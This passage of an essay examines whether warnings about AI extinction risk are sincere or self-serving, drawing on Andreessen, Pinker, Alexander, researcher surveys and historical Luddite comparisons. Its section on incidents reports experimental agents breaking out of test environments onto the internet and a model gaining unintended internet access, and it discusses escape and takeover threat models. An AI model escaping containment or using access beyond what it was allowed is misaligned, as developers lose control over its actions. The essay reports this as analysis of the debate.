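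He answered that AI is mathematics and code, has no goals, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. But a machine can do harm without being alive. A chess program beats people without wanting anything, and the usual worry about AI is that a very capable system will do damage while carrying out a task someone gave it.

By October 2023 Andreessen had mostly stopped arguing the point. His 5,221-word "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (the count is from Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause*, 2023) listed "existential risk" among the names for a "mass demoralization campaign" that it said had lasted sixty years. The list, quoted in 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, also included "sustainability" and "risk management".

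RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump posted six messages in a day, calling the fear that AI would destroy the world a hoax "even wilder" than global warming. A few days later, Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, partly agreed, calling the alarm "a toxic mixture of eschatological hysteria and Luddism" and adding that scare stories benefit the industry by keeping AI in the news. People in the industry can't easily be both hysterical and calculating, but those who are calculating could benefit from hysteria among outsiders.

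### Whether the comparison with earlier resistance fits

AI safety concerns differ from earlier objections in who raises them, and also in how easily anyone can check them.

| Who objected | What they stood to lose | What they predicted | What could prove them wrong | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yorkshire croppers, 1812 | Their trade | The shearing frame would leave them without work | Croppers' employment and pay | No shearing frames |
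| Paris typesetters, 1849 | Pay and exclusivity | Women typesetters would harm morals and the trade | Conduct and pay in shops that hired women | No women typesetters |
| Neighbours of data centres, 2026 | Quiet, and money for bills | Noise and dearer electricity | Sound meters and electricity bills | Bans, pauses or a public vote |
| AI researchers who warn of catastrophe | Little, and many gain from AI | Large-scale harm, possibly extinction | Tests of AI systems, but only in part | Slower development, testing and regulation |

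In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Seventy-two percent wanted safety research to have higher priority. Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer, and their percentages are opinions rather than measurements. Still, these people know how AI works and make their living from it, whereas the shearing frame offered croppers no such living.

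AI may eventually take over the researchers' own work, which would threaten their livelihoods too, but that can't explain the earliest warnings. In 2013, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing whether superintelligence might destroy humanity, and he didn't work in the technology industry at the time.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun form a very small comparison group. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. In 2023 Hinton left Google to warn about AI full time, and Bengio began campaigning too. LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried. The three have similar expertise and rank, so differences in these can't explain their disagreement. LeCun's company gives him an interest in reassuring people, but he may still be right.

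The comparison with the Luddites fits some campaigners better than others. DJangi describes PauseAI, a protest group, as having taken up the Luddite mantle. The group objects to AI's economic effects as well as to the risk of extinction. An illustrator who joins might worry about both her income and human survival.

### What would refute the warnings

Andreessen asked a good question: what evidence would falsify the claim that AI might kill everyone? A cropper's forecast could be checked against wage records, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time for the answer to be useful. If someone puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent, no number of years without it would prove them wrong.

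A few forecasts have dates. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who cited the survey, also helped write "AI 2027", a scenario published in 2025. In one of its endings, an AI kills almost everybody with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes this passage with disbelief. If this has not happened by 2031, that ending will have been wrong, but Alexander could still believe in the danger.

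Pinker, a psychologist, also objects to Alexander's odds of one in five to one in three. He calls such numbers "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins, 2026, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*). Pinker has a point, since nobody can work out the odds from a record of past cases, but the same problem affects anyone who says the chance is close to zero.

The steps that would lead to a catastrophe are easier to check. If AI systems can escape human control, some of today's weaker systems should occasionally get past the barriers around them, and developers should sometimes fail to notice. If much more capable systems kept passing hard tests of their behaviour, that would be a good reason to worry less. These parts of the warning are substantive in the same way as a weaver's forecast about his pay. Whether an escaped program would lead to human extinction is still a matter of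 argument.

### Regulatory advantage, prestige and money

If displacement doesn't explain the warnings, commercial self-interest might explain some of them. Andreessen borrowed an economists' story about Prohibition, in which Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and bootleggers wanted the ban because they could profit from it. In his view, the bootleggers of AI are companies that want regulation to protect them from competitors, and bootleggers usually win. His example was American banking reform after the 2008 crisis, when reformers wanted to break up the biggest banks but those banks ended up larger.

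This could happen with AI. A licence that costs millions would be a nuisance to OpenAI but could put a small competitor out of business. It would then work as an exclusionary remedy, much like the printing unions' rules about who could run a linotype. A limit that applied only to the largest models would instead fall on the richest companies, because only they build such models. The rules a company asks for are therefore better evidence of its motive than its warnings are.

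Trump found the companies' position suspicious for a different reason. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). If the regulation really would bankrupt them, profit can't be their motive for requesting it, and their warning deserves more attention than one that serves their interests.

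Alexander argues that Amodei's beliefs about AI predate his business. By 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei was publicly worrying about an arms race between AI developers. He hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how they could raise more money and win.

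This is good evidence that Amodei's concern was not invented to sell a product. But his company may still use the concern to its advantage, and a coalition of existing laboratories could keep newcomers out. Alexander therefore goes too far when he calls every story about corporate motives "clearly false". *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) argues more carefully that the developers may be serving themselves, but that dismissing the danger could still be catastrophic.

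Andreessen also suggested that some people warn about AI to gain prestige. After the physicist Robert Oppenheimer agonised over his part in building the atomic bomb, John von Neumann remarked that "some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin". By the same reasoning, a researcher who says he may have doomed humanity is boasting about the importance of his work.

Prestige could explain some warnings from people who built AI. It doesn't explain Hawking's, since he had no such work to boast about, or why LeCun, who can claim as much credit as Hinton, doesn't give the same warning. Some people have also risked or given up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and probably gave up millions, though his resignation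 thread had 173 million views within weeks, and the fame may have made up for the lost money. Their sacrifices make it likely that they believe what they say, but they could still be mistaken.

Andreessen's best argument was that people should watch what AI companies do. The companies that warn about AI keep building it. They usually answer that a less careful competitor would build it anyway. That may be true, but a company that cared only about profit would say the same.

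He also said that professional safety researchers are "paid to be doomers". The people who attack them often have a financial interest too. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling safety advocates a "doomer cult" or linking them to the "woke left". All nine became much more common after Coxon resigned. Much of the activity came from accounts, including a16z's, connected to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House. Some of the heaviest posters had no known ties to the industry.

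### The claim that developers feed a moral panic

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, give the most developed account of how AI companies might profit from fear. They describe the alarm over AI as an inverted moral panic. In Cohen's account, officials and newspapers stir up fear of a group with little power. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the chief executives, leading scientists and investors of AI companies are raising the alarm about AI themselves, and that people fear an imaginary, far more powerful version of what those companies sell.

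They think this benefits the companies in several ways:

- A product that might destroy civilisation must be powerful, so the warning doubles as advertising.
- Talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from electricity, water, working conditions and the use of other people's data.
- If the danger is unprecedented, only insiders seem qualified to deal with it.
- When something goes wrong, a company can blame an unpredictable "rogue" agent instead of its own poor security.

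On this view, even hostile protesters help the companies when they treat "AI" as one menacing thing, because they repeat the companies' own exaggeration. The term covers everything from transcription software to imaginary superintelligence. Luccioni and LaCroix describe anti-AI posters that mix killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water use.

Their point about vagueness is good. The Nottinghamshire knitters said exactly which frames they objected to, and a safety concern is likewise easier to assess when the people raising it specify the kind of system and what it might do. Evidence that an experimental agent broke out of a test doesn't show that transcription software is dangerous. Their point about blame is also fair, because a company is responsible for its security even if its software behaves unpredictably.

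The claim that companies started the alarm is weaker. Hawking was giving these warnings in 2015, years before any of the companies had a chatbot to sell, so Philip Ball goes too far in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* when he calls extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". Most of the researchers surveyed in 2024 were academics. Alarm also seems unreliable as advertising, since the alarm of September 2026 sent stocks falling, according to RTL Today, though a company might still gain from the publicity in the long run.

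Talk of extinction also didn't stop people from worrying about data centres. Two months after it filled the news, voters across the United States approved dozens of measures to restrict them. Without such talk, voters might have paid even more attention to water or working conditions, but it can't have distracted them much.

To justify calling extinction warnings a moral panic, Luccioni and LaCroix would also need to show that the risk is small, which they can't do by pointing to the companies' motives.

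### What incidents and tests show

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents got onto the internet and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and data. RTL Today says they broke out of secure testing spaces and coordinated an attack. Luccioni and LaCroix say more mildly that the agents went there to examine datasets. Either way, the agents went where their developers had not intended, which Hertzmann's systems of 2018 could hardly have done.

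*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a later incident in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now trains such models without live internet access, and says a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

A pause is better evidence of concern than a speech because the company loses time by pausing. But this pause lasted only eleven days, and the account of it comes from OpenAI. The incident supports the claim that developers can lose control of what a model has access to, but it is much weaker evidence that a model could resist attempts to shut it down.

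In October 2026, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, and much less because of the company's safeguards and training. METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

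This review should reassure anyone who thinks today's models are about to kill everyone. But if the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, it could rise as the models improve, and the companies are trying hard to improve them. METR was a target of the attacks Johnston collected, but a group that wanted only to frighten people would hardly have agreed that the present risk was low.

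### Critics who dispute the forecasts

Many sceptics don't accuse anyone of fear or fraud. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. But they expect people and organisations to change slowly, and think this will limit the speed of AI's effects more than the technology itself will. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

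Kapoor and his colleagues would have to change their minds if, for example, AI became as good at running a company as it is at proving theorems, and firms handed their decisions over to it within a year or two. They also propose remedies, including institutional reform and resilience, which means making society better able to withstand AI's harms. They call resilience the most neglected defence.

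Pinker's views are closer to this group's than his jokes suggest. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he accepts that AI's dangers are real but thinks "doomerism" may be counterproductive. Robbins, writing as a mock Ayn Rand, points out that Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. Safety advocates attack character too. Despite agreeing with Pinker on these points, Alexander called his public writing on AI "dishonorable" in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026).

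Other critics take AI's risks seriously but worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from likelier harms. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, is more concerned that AI will destabilise the economy and society. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, calls the problems AI causes "widespread and multiplying" but doesn't think any of them involves "a digital demon that kills us all".

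### How common dismissal is

Examples of people calling AI safety concerns Luddism, panic or a hoax are easy to find, but they don't show how common the view is. Johnston's 10,000 tweets don't either, because he collected them by searching for attacks. A better study would take a random sample of articles and speeches about AI risk and count how many address only the argument, only motives, or both.

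Critics may also be most dismissive when warnings are having an effect, so a burst of ridicule is poor evidence that people are ignoring the warnings. Andreessen wrote his first essay because the alarm had reached Washington, and the backlash that Johnston studied followed Coxon's resignation and a call from Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk to slow down.

Political leaders in the United States are divided. Stan reports that Vice-President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed Trump, while Democrats called on Congress to act. Elsewhere, officials have mostly taken the warnings seriously. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, spoke of "unprecedented risks" on the same day that Trump called them a hoax. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, according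 to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

Governments and companies that take a warning seriously may still do little about it. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". But The Next Web (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.
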